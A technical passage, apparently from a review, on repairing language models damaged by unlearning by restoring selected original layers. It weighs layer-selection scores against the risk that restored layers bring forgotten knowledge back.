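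The search is this fast because it uses a very simple task, called Constrained Random Character. Each of 40 prompts asks for a random digit or letter from a stated range and nothing else, for example an integer from 0 to 5. The researchers don't need to generate any text, since they can read the probabilities of all possible answers from the model's first prediction. Q is the total probability of the valid answers. D is the entropy of the valid answers after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one:

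D = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Both scores are then averaged over the prompts. Suppose a post-trained model gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.99 and invalid answers the remaining 0.01. Its Q is 0.99 and its D is 0. A hybrid that gives each of the six digits a probability of 0.15 has a Q of 0.90 and a D of log 6, about 1.79, the maximum for six answers.

Zhang, Wang and Soh set q_min at 90 percent of the post-trained model's Q. In the example, this threshold is 0.891, so the hybrid just passes. Among the ranges that passed, they chose the one with the highest D: layers 12 to 17 for Llama-3.1-8B, 12 to 27 for Qwen2.5-7B and 17 to 27 for Gemma-2-9B. They used these ranges in every later test.

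On poems, stories and jokes, restoration raised diversity by 42.5 percent on average and lowered a judge model's quality rating by 2.1 percent. Uniform interpolation, which uses one fraction for all weights, raised diversity by 27.3 percent and lowered the rating by 6.0 percent. The comparison is fair because the researchers had tuned that fraction on the same random-character task.

The table shows results for 40 questions with many correct answers, such as the one about national parks. Each model answered every question 128 times. Precision is the percentage of answers that were correct, and coverage is the percentage of the listed correct answers that the model gave at least once. The last two rows show models with as many restored layers as the selected range contains, but at the beginning or end of the model.

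| Model | Precision, Llama | Coverage, Llama | Precision, Gemma | Coverage, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained | 98.6 | 20.4 | 99.4 | 9.6 |
| Uniform interpolation | 98.1 | 28.5 | 99.3 | 12.1 |
| Selected range restored | 96.8 | 46.1 | 97.8 | 30.7 |
| First layers restored | 97.0 | 20.1 | 99.2 | 9.4 |
| Last layers restored | 90.1 | 27.4 | 95.1 | 23.0 |

The results depend on which layers are restored. Restoring the first layers brought back no variety. Restoring the last layers brought back less variety than the selected range did, and reduced precision more. The selected range still increased variety when the researchers sampled more freely and when they asked for several answers in one reply.

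The same comparison for Qwen can't be right as printed. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so its last 16 are layers 12 to 27, which is also the selected range. Yet the paper reports a precision of 97.8 percent for the selected range and 69.5 percent for the last layers, so it must misstate at least one of the ranges. Its diversity scores for Qwen's poems and stories are also identical to three decimals for all three models, probably because of a copying error. These figures affect the averages for creative writing but not the results for Llama and Gemma.

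In a test on school mathematics, the Llama hybrid solved 94.7 percent of the problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 66.3 percent for the post-trained model. This comparison overstates the benefit because the researchers used only problems that the post-trained model had got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, so the test could not reveal problems that restoration made harder. They note that they tested only models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters and restored only whole layers. Their suggestions for future work include giving each layer its own fraction.

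These experiments are relevant to unlearning because the hybrids reversed one effect of later training, the loss of variety, while keeping another, the ability to follow instructions. A repaired model would have to regain fluency without revealing the forgotten material, which is harder for two reasons. First, both parents in these experiments already wrote fluent text, whereas a damaged unlearned model doesn't. Second, some of the regained variety consisted of facts. The Llama hybrid named Acadia, Everglades and Glacier, parks that the post-trained model could presumably name but seldom did. An email address that unlearning had only suppressed might return in the same way.

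The method would also need a different search task, because a developer cannot detect a loop or a leaked sentence from a single predicted token. The developer would look for the hybrid that writes most fluently while keeping leakage below a set limit. If generating and checking longer answers took ten minutes per hybrid, testing 528 ranges would take 88 hours, so using scores to narrow down the candidates first would save a lot of time.

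### Why layers from related models can fail together

A hybrid can fail even if both of its parents work. In a hypothetical two-layer model, the original layers multiply their inputs by 2 and by 3, so the output is six times the input. If further training changes the factors to −2 and −3, the output remains the same. But a hybrid with the factors 2 and −3 returns minus six times the input, unlike either parent. The mismatch is usually milder in a transformer, because its layers add to the hidden state instead of replacing it and short fine-tuning rarely changes weights this drastically. It still occurs because training adjusts layers to each other.

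In a hybrid, the mismatch arises at the boundaries, where a layer from one model takes its input from a layer of the other. Restoring one contiguous range creates at most two boundaries, while restoring every other layer of a 32-layer model creates 31. This is another reason to restore a contiguous range, besides having fewer combinations to search.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, give the starkest example of such a failure. They trained small models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of factual information each model stored per parameter. The transformer layers were ternary, so each weight could take only three values. Some models learned many facts and then appeared to lose most of them late in training, which the researchers call collapse. The researchers then combined the transformer layers of one checkpoint with the embedding and unembedding matrices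 of another. Every combination involving a collapsed checkpoint scored zero, and its predictions were worse than uniform guessing.

For comparison, they took one healthy parent, which stored 0.338 bits per parameter, and trained copies of it for 250 more passes through the data at several learning rates. They then put matrices from the parent into each copy and from each copy into the parent.

| Learning rate | Copy on its own | After exchange | Share of parent's score |
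|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.348 | 0.281 and 0.303 | 86% |
| 0.0004 | 0.353 | 0.286 and 0.297 | 86% |
| 0.0003 | 0.305 | 0.019 and 0.014 | 5% |
| 0.0001 | 0.117 | 0.000 and 0.000 | 0% |

The copy trained at 0.0003 still had 90 percent of its parent's score on its own, but hardly any of that remained after the exchange. Two working models that share an ancestor can therefore be incompatible. This was a harsh test, though. The models had only about 27 million parameters, and most unlearning runs are far shorter than 250 passes through more than a million biographies. Ternary models may also be unusually sensitive to changes in their weights. The experiment also exchanged the matrices at both ends of the model, which a layer swap normally leaves in place.

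Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, built hybrids much closer to those a repair would need. They fine-tuned three speech recognition models on Chinese dialects and saved a checkpoint after each of the first ten updates. In several runs, recognition collapsed within these updates and later recovered. For every checkpoint and every depth n, they built one hybrid with pre-trained layers up to n and fine-tuned layers after it, and another with the order reversed. They measured the percentage of wrong characters in the transcripts.

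The error curves show strong incompatibility while recognition was at its worst, and smoother transitions once it had begun to recover. The depth with the greatest mismatch differed between models and even between checkpoints of the same run, so a range of layers that works for one unlearned model may fail for another, or for the same model a few steps later. At the highest learning rate, 0.001, recognition never recovered properly and no region of pre-trained layers consistently restored it, so some damage is evidently too widespread for a partial swap to repair. Transcribing speech differs from writing free text, but this experiment did put original layers into a model that further training had broken.

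Other swaps have worked well. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied a contiguous range of layers from models trained for reasoning into instruction-tuned models with the same ancestor. They tested six pairs from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families, and each range made up 15 to 35 percent of the layers. Accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose by 3.2, 4.2 and 5.1 points on average. The new models still solved 91.9 percent of the problems that the instruction-tuned models had solved. With equally wide ranges from elsewhere, the figure was 82.2 percent, so even a poorly placed range usually left a working model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model was more fragile and still solved 80.1 percent with the chosen range and 56.1 percent with the others.

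Lee and colleagues also tested factual recall, which matters because a repair should restore skills without restoring facts. In five of the six pairs, the reasoning-trained donor scored 7.6 to 21.8 points higher on trivia questions than the instruction-tuned model. After the swap, the hybrid's accuracy stayed closer to the instruction-tuned model's. The chosen layers improved mathematics without transferring most of the donor's advantage in facts. But Lee and colleagues had chosen them for mathematics, and particular facts may have transferred even though average trivia accuracy changed little.

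Yoon and colleagues moved individual attention and MLP matrices between Phi-3 and Phi-3.5, and between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B. With answers of up to 512 tokens, transplanting eight matrices from Phi-3.5 raised Phi-3's accuracy from 36 to 40 percent, equal to Phi-3.5's. The test had only 50 mathematics questions, so the gain was two questions, and the researchers reported the best of five transplant sizes on those same questions. The result shows that the parts can work together but is weak evidence of how much a transplant helps.

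In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) transferred safety training from an English model to models for languages with little training data. Their method swaps some modules and blends others, so m can be a fraction or a whole number. The resulting models gave fewer harmful answers and performed about as well as before on general benchmarks.

All these successful swaps combined two models that already worked. A repair starts from a damaged model, and the worse the damage, the more doubtful it is that the model's layers will be compatible with the original ones. Compatibility probably also depends on the unlearning method. RMU barely changes the hidden states on harmless text, so original layers should receive nearly the same input there as in the original model. Later layers can also use a related model's hidden states. *TULIP* (2026) describes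 a test in which a model that had never seen the forget set completed the forgotten answer from the intermediate hidden state of a model that had. After long gradient ascent, by contrast, every layer's output may be far from the original, even on harmless text. Restoring a few layers then seems unlikely to be enough, and restoring many comes close to undoing the unlearning.

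## Choosing which layers to replace

Several scores may shorten the search over layer ranges by helping to distinguish layers that suppress the forgotten material from layers where unlearning mostly made the text less fluent. The evidence for them is indirect, because researchers designed them to choose layers for editing or to analyse a finished edit. It is not yet known whether they also identify good layers to restore.

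### Four scores

The simplest score is the size of the weight change in each layer, relative to the size of the weights:

C(ℓ) = ‖θu(ℓ) − θ0(ℓ)‖ / ‖θ0(ℓ)‖

Here θ(ℓ) denotes the weights of layer ℓ, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Computing the score requires no data. A score of zero rules a layer out because its weights have not changed. Other scores are harder to interpret, because a small change can matter more than a large one.

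*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the weight changes made by unlearning reveal where knowledge was stored. The researchers trained models on the personal details of six groups of invented people. Training on each group could change only its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights, so the researchers knew which weights stored the details to be forgotten. After unlearning, they scored every weight by the size and direction of its change, trying several scores and reporting the best. They then measured the probability that a randomly chosen storing weight scored higher than a randomly chosen other weight, where 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in a 1-billion-parameter model, the unlearning method SimNPO reached only 0.515. It had removed the addresses from the output while changing the storing weights hardly more than any others. The experiment can't rank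 layers, because the storing weights were scattered at random over all but the last two. But it is a good reason not to assume that the most changed layer held the knowledge.

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, use gradients instead. Their method, FOM-UL, gives each layer the score

Sig(ℓ) = ‖∇L_forget‖ / (‖∇L_retain‖ + ε)

Both losses are ordinary prediction losses, the gradients are with respect to the weights of layer ℓ, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. A layer with a forget gradient of size 6 and a retain gradient of size 2 scores about 3. In a high-scoring layer, a small weight change can greatly affect the answers to be forgotten while having little effect on the retained ones. FOM-UL computes the scores once, on the original model, and trains only the highest-scoring layers. If the model still recalls too much, FOM-UL adds the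 next layer in the ranking.

A repair would use the ranking the other way round, keeping the unlearned version of high-scoring layers and restoring low-scoring ones. The weakness of this idea is that Sig measures what a change to a layer could do, whereas a repair depends on what unlearning actually did there. Ranjan and colleagues justify their score with a first-order approximation, in which the change in loss equals the gradient multiplied by the weight change. The same approximation yields a score for the finished edit, though they don't propose it:

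ΔL(ℓ) ≈ ⟨∇L(θu), θ0(ℓ) − θu(ℓ)⟩

The brackets denote the sum of each weight's gradient times its change. This sum estimates how the loss would change if layer ℓ went back to its original weights. A large negative value is a reason to restore the layer when measured on retain text, but a reason not to when measured on the forget set. Restoring a whole layer may be too big a step for the approximation to hold, so the score can only suggest which layers to test first.

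A third score compares hidden states:

S(ℓ) = mean over prompts x of cos(h_u(ℓ, x), h_0(ℓ, x))

h_u and h_0 are the hidden states after layer ℓ in the unlearned and the original model. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison at the last token of each question. A fall in S on harmless prompts shows where the damage appears. Even unrelated questions have similar hidden states by this measure, so the absolute value of S is much less informative than its change from layer to layer. S at each layer also reflects edits to earlier layers, so a fall at layer 20 may come from one of those edits. To check whether layer 20 itself contributes, a developer can take the hidden state that enters it in the unlearned model, run that state through both models' versions of the layer, and compare the outputs.

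The fourth score is the depth at which the forgotten answer becomes readable. *TULIP* finds it with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate hidden state as if it were the last one:

t̂(k, x) = the token with the highest score in W_U φ(h(k, x))

ℓ̂(x) = the smallest ℓ such that t̂(k, x) = t for every k ≥ ℓ

W_U is the unembedding matrix, φ is the model's final normalisation and t is the correct next token of the forgotten answer. If t ranks first after layer 19, drops to a lower rank after layer 20 and ranks first again from layer 23 to the end, ℓ̂ is 23. A developer has to compute ℓ̂ on the original model, because t may never rank first in the unlearned one.

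### Forming an answer and reading it out

The fourth score is based on an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and the TOFU split that removes 5 percent of the authors. *TULIP* uses two models, a target model trained on all the authors and a reference model trained without the removed ones. Both receive the same question and correct beginning of the answer. The experimenters then replace the reference model's hidden state at the last position after layer ℓ with the corresponding hidden state from the target model. The reference model's remaining layers finish the computation.

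This graft raised the reference model's accuracy on the tokens of the forgotten answers from 61 to 100 percent. The model presumably predicted 61 percent correctly without the graft because many of the tokens are function words or follow from the context. Its later layers had never learned the forgotten facts, so they must have come from the grafted vector. A graft after the last layer would succeed almost automatically, because only the normalisation and the unembedding remain, so the earliest layer from which the graft keeps working is more informative. That layer varied widely from token to token.

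*TULIP* concludes that a model produces an answer in two stages. The layers up to some boundary form the answer by linking the question to the correct token and encoding that token in the hidden state. The later layers read the token out, a general skill that the reference model also has. Unlearning should therefore disrupt only the first stage.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (*Mechanistic Unlearning*, 2025) likewise use knowledge of a model's internal mechanisms to decide where to edit. They hypothesise that edits are more robust in the MLPs that look up a fact than in the later components that extract it, because an attacker could find another way to extract a fact that is still in the hidden state.

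If the two stages are separate, the readout layers look like natural candidates for restoration. The best support comes from a test in which *TULIP* applied older unlearning losses at each token's own boundary, so training on that token left the later layers unchanged. Forget quality in the table is a p-value from a comparison with the reference model, and a higher value means the two models are harder to tell apart. The reference model's utility was 0.943.

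| Method | Utility, usual | Utility, at boundary | Forget quality, usual | Forget quality, at boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.942 | 0.937 | 0.088 | 0.394 |
| SimNPO | 0.875 | 0.940 | 0.003 | 0.112 |
| NPO | 0.859 | 0.945 | 0.394 | 0.545 |
| Gradient difference | 0.797 | 0.944 | 0.000000004 | 0.0001 |

The three methods that normally apply their loss at the output reduced utility much less when they applied it at the boundary. Each result comes from a single run, and the utility score measures overlap with correct answers, so it does not assess fluency directly. Still, the results suggest that edits to readout layers cause much of the damage.

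They do not show that a developer can safely restore those layers afterwards. In this test, all the forgetting had to happen at or below the boundary, whereas ordinary NPO can leave formation intact and suppress the answer in later layers. If the original readout layers were then restored, they would receive a hidden state that still contains the answer, and the graft shows that even layers from a model that never learned the fact can read it out. The original model's late layers were also trained on the forgotten data, so they may contribute knowledge themselves.

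The logit lens offers a quick check of which layers to replace. If the forgotten answer still ranks first at some middle layer of the unlearned model and disappears later, the later layers are suppressing it and should stay as they are. If the answer never appears, restoring the later layers is less risky, though the answer may be present in a form the lens can't detect. The choice is also difficult because tokens vary widely. A layer that reads out one answer may still be forming another, but a hybrid uses the same layers for every prompt.

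### The disagreement over depth

Studies that compare editing depths reach conflicting results. Ranjan and colleagues trained different sets of layers in Llama-3.2-1B with the same unlearning objective. In the table, recall is the overlap between the model's output and the forgotten text, and utility is the overlap between its output and the correct answers on the retain set, both scored from 0 to 10.

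| Layers trained | Recall of forgotten text | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.80 | 2.90 |
| Four early layers | 4.80 | 2.05 |
| One late layer | 2.35 | 2.85 |
| Two late layers | 1.90 | 2.89 |
| Four middle to late layers | 1.42 | 2.91 |
| Twelve layers from all depths | 1.28 | 2.80 |
| Layers selected with Sig | 1.24 | 2.90 |

Replacing four early layers produced little forgetting and reduced utility more than any other choice, while replacing four middle to late layers removed most of the recall without reducing utility. These figures call for some caution because the paper reports exactly the same four scores for the original model on TOFU, on both MUSE datasets and on a fourth benchmark, which is implausible for such different texts.

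Geometric Unlearning, the method that Tan and colleagues use to make a model express uncertainty, also works best at late layers. It pulls the hidden states around a forgotten name towards those the model has when it refuses or says it is unsure. Tan and colleagues applied this loss at different depths of LLaMA3.2-1B and measured extraction strength, which is high when the model can complete a forgotten answer from a short beginning. Even after 40 epochs, extraction strength was 0.498 with the loss on the first layer and 0.487 with it on a middle layer. It fell to 0.182 after 22 epochs with the loss on the last layer, and to 0.165 with it on the last five. Utility stayed between 0.568 and 0.591 throughout.

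Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, found the opposite. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on exam questions in seven languages, then used RMU to remove chemistry knowledge, training only a single layer. The unlearning data were in English, Spanish and Portuguese, so the German results show whether the effects carry over to another language. The table gives accuracy in percent.

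| Layer trained | Chemistry, English | History and law, English | History and law, German |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 84.0 | 58.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 63.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 77.0 | 49.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 79.0 | 56.0 |
| 30 | 86.0 | 84.0 | 58.0 |

Editing layer 30 had no effect, and editing layer 2 removed the chemistry knowledge but ruined German. Only edits to the middle layers removed the chemistry while preserving other knowledge. These edits may have been too strong, though. The model scored 12 percent on English chemistry before any training on the exam questions, so a score of 0 or 2 percent after editing may mean that it no longer gives usable answers to them.

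Xiang and colleagues studied which layers unlearning changes when the method does not target a particular layer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer "I don't know" to questions about forgotten TOFU authors and compared its hidden states before and after unlearning. The hidden states stayed similar through the early and middle layers and diverged in the late ones. Gemma-2-9B showed similar patterns, as did models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO. The researchers interpret this as a sign that unlearning suppresses knowledge that is still present in earlier layers. However, a second analysis, using questions in Chinese, separated the two models' hidden states from about layer 10 onward.

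### What could explain it

Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "layer". In FOM-UL and in the work of Li and colleagues, it means the layer whose weights change while all others stay frozen, whereas in Geometric Unlearning it means the layer whose hidden state the loss constrains. A loss on the last layer sends gradients to every trainable layer below it, so when such a loss succeeds, the effective weight changes may be in earlier layers.

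*TULIP* found the same pattern with its own loss. When all prompts shared one fixed layer, forgetting was best with the loss near the penultimate layer, which *TULIP* attributes to the loss changing more layers when placed there. The late-layer result for Geometric Unlearning therefore does not rule out important edits in the middle of the model. Xiang and colleagues instead measured the depth at which the effect of unlearning becomes visible. That effect may have built up from small edits in many layers, and unlearning does not necessarily work best in the layers where it acts.

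This leaves two studies, FOM-UL and the one by Li and colleagues, that each changed the weights of a single late layer. Recall fell by more than half in one study, and accuracy stayed the same in the other. The studies used different objectives. RMU pushes a hidden state to disrupt the layers after it, and only one layer follows layer 30. A fixed push may also be too weak at layer 30. *TULIP* cites a variant of RMU that adapts the push to the size of each hidden state and also works at later layers.

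But Li and colleagues also tried SimNPO, which lowers the probability of the answer directly, as FOM-UL does. It reduced average chemistry accuracy from 75 percent to zero at layer 9, but only to 69 percent at layer 30. So the objective can't be the whole explanation, unless FOM-UL's stronger, unbounded loss makes the difference. The objective does explain much of the damage from early edits. SimNPO on an early layer lowered average accuracy in history and law only from 59 to 55 percent, while RMU on layer 2 lowered it to 22 percent.

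The tasks may matter more. FOM-UL's recall score falls whenever the wording changes, whether the model still retains the answer or has begun to write nonsense. Exam accuracy falls only if the model chooses the wrong option or fails to give a usable answer. Editing late layers could plausibly change the wording without changing which option the model chooses.

The models differ too. Each of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers makes up a larger share of the model than each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32. The best depth also differs between models of similar size. Li and colleagues' selection method, which looks for layers that represent the same question similarly in different languages, chose layer 9 of 32 in Llama, layer 19 of 28 in Qwen and layer 5 of 30 in BLOOM. Nobody has run both studies' objectives on the same model and task, so the explanation remains a guess.

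These results suggest that the choice of layers depends on the unlearning method, which rules out a fixed rule such as "restore the last layers". After gradient-based unlearning of the whole model, early layers seem the better first candidates, because edits to them in Ranjan and colleagues' experiment did much harm and caused little forgetting. If RMU changed only layer 2, restoring that layer would return the original model.

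### Whether the location of knowledge matters

Choosing which layers to replace assumes that some layers are better places for an edit than others. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested a version of that assumption on value vectors, the presumed store of facts in an MLP. In two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, they ranked the vectors with three published localization methods, applied NPO to the top 10 percent and compared the result with NPO on a random 10 percent. Their main score summarises the trade-off between forgetting and retention over the whole training run, and higher is better. Random selection scored 0.529 on Llama, against 0.491 to 0.525 for the three methods, and 0.582 on OLMo, against 0.508 to 0.542. Its lead on Llama is small, but none of the localization methods beat random selection on either model.

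The three methods might simply have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues built a case in which they knew the right ones:

1. They trained a model on the TOFU retain set, using all its weights.
2. They taught it the forget set while changing only a random 10 percent of the value vectors.
3. They unlearned the forget set by changing either those same vectors or an equally large random set of others.

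They repeated this with four unlearning methods, two models and five random seeds. With NPO on Llama, the trade-off score was 0.619 for the vectors that held the knowledge and 0.625 for the others. No comparison showed a statistically significant difference, and the smallest p-value was 0.31. They then dropped the usual losses and trained each layer's MLP output directly towards that of the model from step 1. The vectors that didn't hold the knowledge could reproduce these outputs about as well as those that did.

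This is strong evidence that an edit almost anywhere in the model can keep knowledge out of its output. It is weaker evidence about whether the edit erases that knowledge, because the study covers only value vectors, inserts the knowledge artificially, and did not test whether it returned after further training.

Boglioni and colleagues ran such a test, allowing gradient difference to change only the weights that stored the personal details. After fine-tuning on other data, fewer email addresses returned than with SimNPO or two methods that search for the relevant components. For phone and driver's licence numbers, the restricted method was no more resistant than SimNPO. The test also didn't include gradient difference on an equally large random set of weights, so it can't separate the effect of location from that of the method and doesn't refute Lee and colleagues. It does make it plausible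 that location matters more for lasting removal than for a model's immediate answers.

Repair differs from the problem in either study because the edit already exists, and the developer needs to find where it is, which may not be where the knowledge is stored. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) supports Hong and colleagues' finding that unlearning mostly suppresses stored knowledge and barely alters the vectors that encode it. A score that locates knowledge could therefore lead the developer to protect layers that unlearning barely changed and restore the layers that suppress the knowledge. The developer can get the safest evidence by restoring a few layers and measuring both fluency and leakage, using the scores only to decide which layers to try first.

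### A worked choice

All the numbers in this example are invented. Gradient ascent has changed every layer of a 32-layer model. The unlearned model writes broken text in 40 percent of its answers to ordinary instructions and leaks the forgotten material in 3 percent of its answers to forget prompts. The developer will accept at most 5 percent leakage and starts by restoring one block of eight layers at a time.

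| Layers restored | Weight change C | Sig | Forgotten answers that form here | Broken text afterwards | Leakage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0.4% | 0.5 | 2% | 28% | 4% |
| 8–15 | 0.5% | 1.8 | 38% | 37% | 9% |
| 16–23 | 0.6% | 1.1 | 45% | 33% | 5% |
| 24–31 | 1.3% | 0.9 | 15% | 9% | 62% |

Two criteria favor restoring layers 24–31. Unlearning changed their weights the most, and they mainly read out answers, since 85 percent of the answers form in earlier layers. Restoring this block also repairs the text best, which means that the edits to it did the most damage. But leakage of the unlearned answers rises to 62 percent, so the same edits were also responsible for most of the suppression.

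A calculation shows how one edit can do both. Suppose that the earlier layers still form a forgotten email address. Before unlearning, at the position where the address begins, its first token has a score of 8, "the" has 5 and "at" has 4, so the softmax gives the address's first token a probability of 94 percent. Gradient ascent lowered the probability of whole answers, including their function words. Suppose its edit to the last block lowers the score of the address's first token by 6 and the score of "the" by 4. The scores are now 2, 1 and 4, and "at" becomes the most likely token, with a probability of 84 percent.

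On a harmless prompt where "the" should score 5 and "at" 4, the same edit lowers the score for "the" to 1, so the model again chooses "at". Restoring the block corrects the harmless sentence, but it also brings back the address that unlearning had removed.

Layers 0–7 rank lowest by Sig, and restoring them is the best single step that stays within the limit, but it only reduces broken text from 40 to 28 percent. Restoring only layers 16–23 also stays within the limit, so the developer tries restoring both blocks together. Broken text falls to 20 percent, but leakage rises to 12 percent, because when only one block was restored, the edit still in the other was limiting leakage. The developer therefore needs to test every combination, even if each part has passed on its own.

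The developer can still divide layers 24–31 into smaller groups. If layers 24–27 cause most of the damage and layers 28–31 do most of the suppressing, restoring only the first four would help. But if the same layer does both, as in the calculation, restoring the whole layer will always bring back the address along with "the".

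## How restored layers can bring removed knowledge back

Restoring a layer to its original version can bring back a removed answer in two ways. Unlearning may have trained the layer to suppress an answer that other layers still produce, and restoring the layer removes that suppression. The original layer may also contain the answer itself. Whether either happens depends on what unlearning did to the rest of the model, so a developer can't tell if a layer is safe to restore by examining that layer alone.

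### A model with one secret

An invented model with two layers shows how this works. It chooses between a secret token and one rival, which always scores 3. The retrieval layer adds 6 to the secret's score, and the output layer leaves the scores as they are. The softmax gives the secret a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6)) = 0.95

Suppose unlearning changes only the output layer, which now subtracts 5 from the secret's score. The secret then scores 1, and its probability falls to 0.12. This is suppression, because the retrieval layer still supplies the secret. Erasure occurs if unlearning instead changes only the retrieval layer, so that it no longer adds anything. The secret then scores 0 and has a probability of 0.05, the same as in a retrained reference. The table adds two mixed cases and gives the secret's probability before and after restoring one layer.

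| What unlearning did | Nothing restored | Output layer restored | Retrieval layer restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer subtracts 5 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Retrieval layer adds 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Retrieval layer adds 0, output layer subtracts 5 | below 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Retrieval layer adds 4, output layer subtracts 5 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

Restoring the output layer brings back a secret that was suppressed but not one that was erased, and the reverse is true of the retrieval layer. Even perfect erasure gives no protection if the restored layers come from a donor model that still contains the secret.

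The model in the last row leaks less than the purely suppressed one, but restoring its output layer raises the secret's probability to 0.73, because the retrieval layer has kept two thirds of its contribution. A test that finds low leakage before a swap therefore doesn't predict low leakage afterwards.

Using a donor that was never trained on the secret solves only part of the problem. Copying its retrieval layer is safe because that layer adds nothing. But its output layer does not subtract 5, so copying that layer into the suppressed model restores the secret, just as the original output layer would.

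### What came back when researchers inserted activations

The closest thing to a test of these cases in real language models is the 2024 experiment in which Hong and colleagues restored coefficients, value vectors and attention outputs in unlearned models. In symbols, the two stages of an MLP are:

m = f(W_K x)

MLP(x) = m W_V

Here x is the hidden state entering the MLP, W_K holds the weights of the first stage, f is a nonlinear function, m is the list of coefficients, and the rows of W_V are the value vectors.

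Unlearning each concept used 6,000 passages from OLMo's own pretraining data or from a replica of LLaMA's. Restoring value vectors recovered almost nothing, and restoring attention outputs recovered a moderate amount. Restoring coefficients in the last two or three layers scored 0.8 or more, meaning that it removed at least 80 percent of the squared difference between the unlearned model's token scores and the original's.

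Restoring attention outputs also changes the coefficients in later layers, so some of their effect might come from those coefficients. A stricter version of the experiment restored one component at a time and held the other two at their unlearned values. Attention outputs alone then reached only about 0.08 on LLaMA and 0.2 on OLMo, while coefficients in the last three layers still reached 0.8 or more. Most of attention's apparent effect had therefore come through the later MLPs.

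This is good evidence that the difference in output arises mainly in the last few MLPs. The evidence that forgotten answers returned is weaker, because the recovery score compares token scores and doesn't measure whether the model states the fact. If unlearning raised every token's score by 2, the model would write the same text, but the mean squared difference would be 4. Undoing that shift would count as complete recovery.

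If unlearning barely changed the value vectors, putting the old ones back would barely change the model. This could explain the near-zero result for value vectors, so the result doesn't show that they contain no knowledge.

### Why copying weights can give a different result

The large scores came from activation patching, which inserts activations, whereas a layer swap copies weights. A coefficient recorded in layer 30 of the original model depends on everything that model computed in layers 0 to 29, and a swap transfers none of that computation.

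In a hypothetical example, a neuron's coefficient is one weight times one input, which is 2 × 4 = 8 in the original model. After unlearning, the coefficient is 2, either because the weight has changed or because earlier layers now supply a different input.

| What unlearning changed | Coefficient after unlearning | Original coefficient inserted | Original weight copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weight, from 2 to 0.5 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 8 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
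| The input, from 4 to 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 8 | 2 × 1 = 2 |

Inserting the coefficients works whether the change was in W_K, the weights that compute them, or elsewhere, so it doesn't show where the change was. Copying W_K works only if W_K itself changed. Hong and colleagues restored W_V as weights but never W_K, so their result doesn't show whether swapping the last three layers would return nearly all of the removed knowledge or almost none of it.

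The two operations give the same result when unlearning left the token embeddings unchanged and the developer restores an unbroken range of layers beginning with the first. Each restored layer then receives its original input and produces its original activations, so the swap brings back everything the original model had computed by the end of that range.

Activation patching also leaves it unclear where a recovered answer came from. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026), which tests 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers, restores features specific to the forgotten class at intermediate layers. If the classifier recognises the class again, the study concludes that unlearning had only suppressed those features. But the restored features might themselves supply the missing information. In *TULIP*'s graft experiment, inserted hidden states made a model produce answers it had never seen, so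 by the same reasoning that model would count as having suppressed knowledge it never had.

Conversely, a successful patch doesn't prove that the inserted state carried the fact. If the receiving model already encodes the fact, its later layers may complete the answer themselves. *TULIP* avoids this problem by using a receiving model that was not trained on the answers. Hong and colleagues couldn't do the same because no version of LLaMA trained without Harry Potter is available.

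### What happened when researchers copied weights

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compared copying the activations of a model's parts with copying their weights. They took pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and looked for the parts responsible for following instructions such as "write only in capital letters". For each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention part) and each MLP neuron, they copied one or the other from the tuned model into the base model, then measured how far an internal signal for the instruction moved towards its value in the tuned model.

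The two rankings overlapped little. The top components were mostly heads in the middle layers when ranked by activations, and mostly neurons in early layers when ranked by weights. Removing the top heads from the activation ranking badly damaged instruction following, but restoring them recovered little of it. Sun and colleagues conclude that these heads pass on a signal that neurons in earlier layers create. High recovery from inserting a component's activations therefore does not reliably predict the effect of restoring its weights.

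They also split the neurons' weights into those that compute the coefficient and those that form the value vector. The coefficient weights identified the important neurons much better. This gives more reason to run the missing test of W_K, although instruction following is a general behavior and may not work like a stored fact.

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) studied facts by fine-tuning four language models on invented film casts. They then copied fine-tuned weights into the pre-trained models and used them only at chosen positions in a sentence: the first actor's name, the last position before the co-star's name, or both. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely. Using the fine-tuned weights at both positions nearly matched the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while using them everywhere except these positions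 gave almost no correct answers.

For some models and sentences, the last position alone was enough for the model to retrieve the co-star, even though pre-trained weights had processed the actor's name. Nief and colleagues traced this retrieval partly to the MLPs in the final layers, which had learned the particular films.

Final layers can also hold part of the answer, which complicates the division between forming an answer and reading it out. Restoring them might bring back a fact even after unlearning has removed it from every earlier layer. The experiment doesn't establish how often this would happen, because it copied the weights of all layers at the last position.

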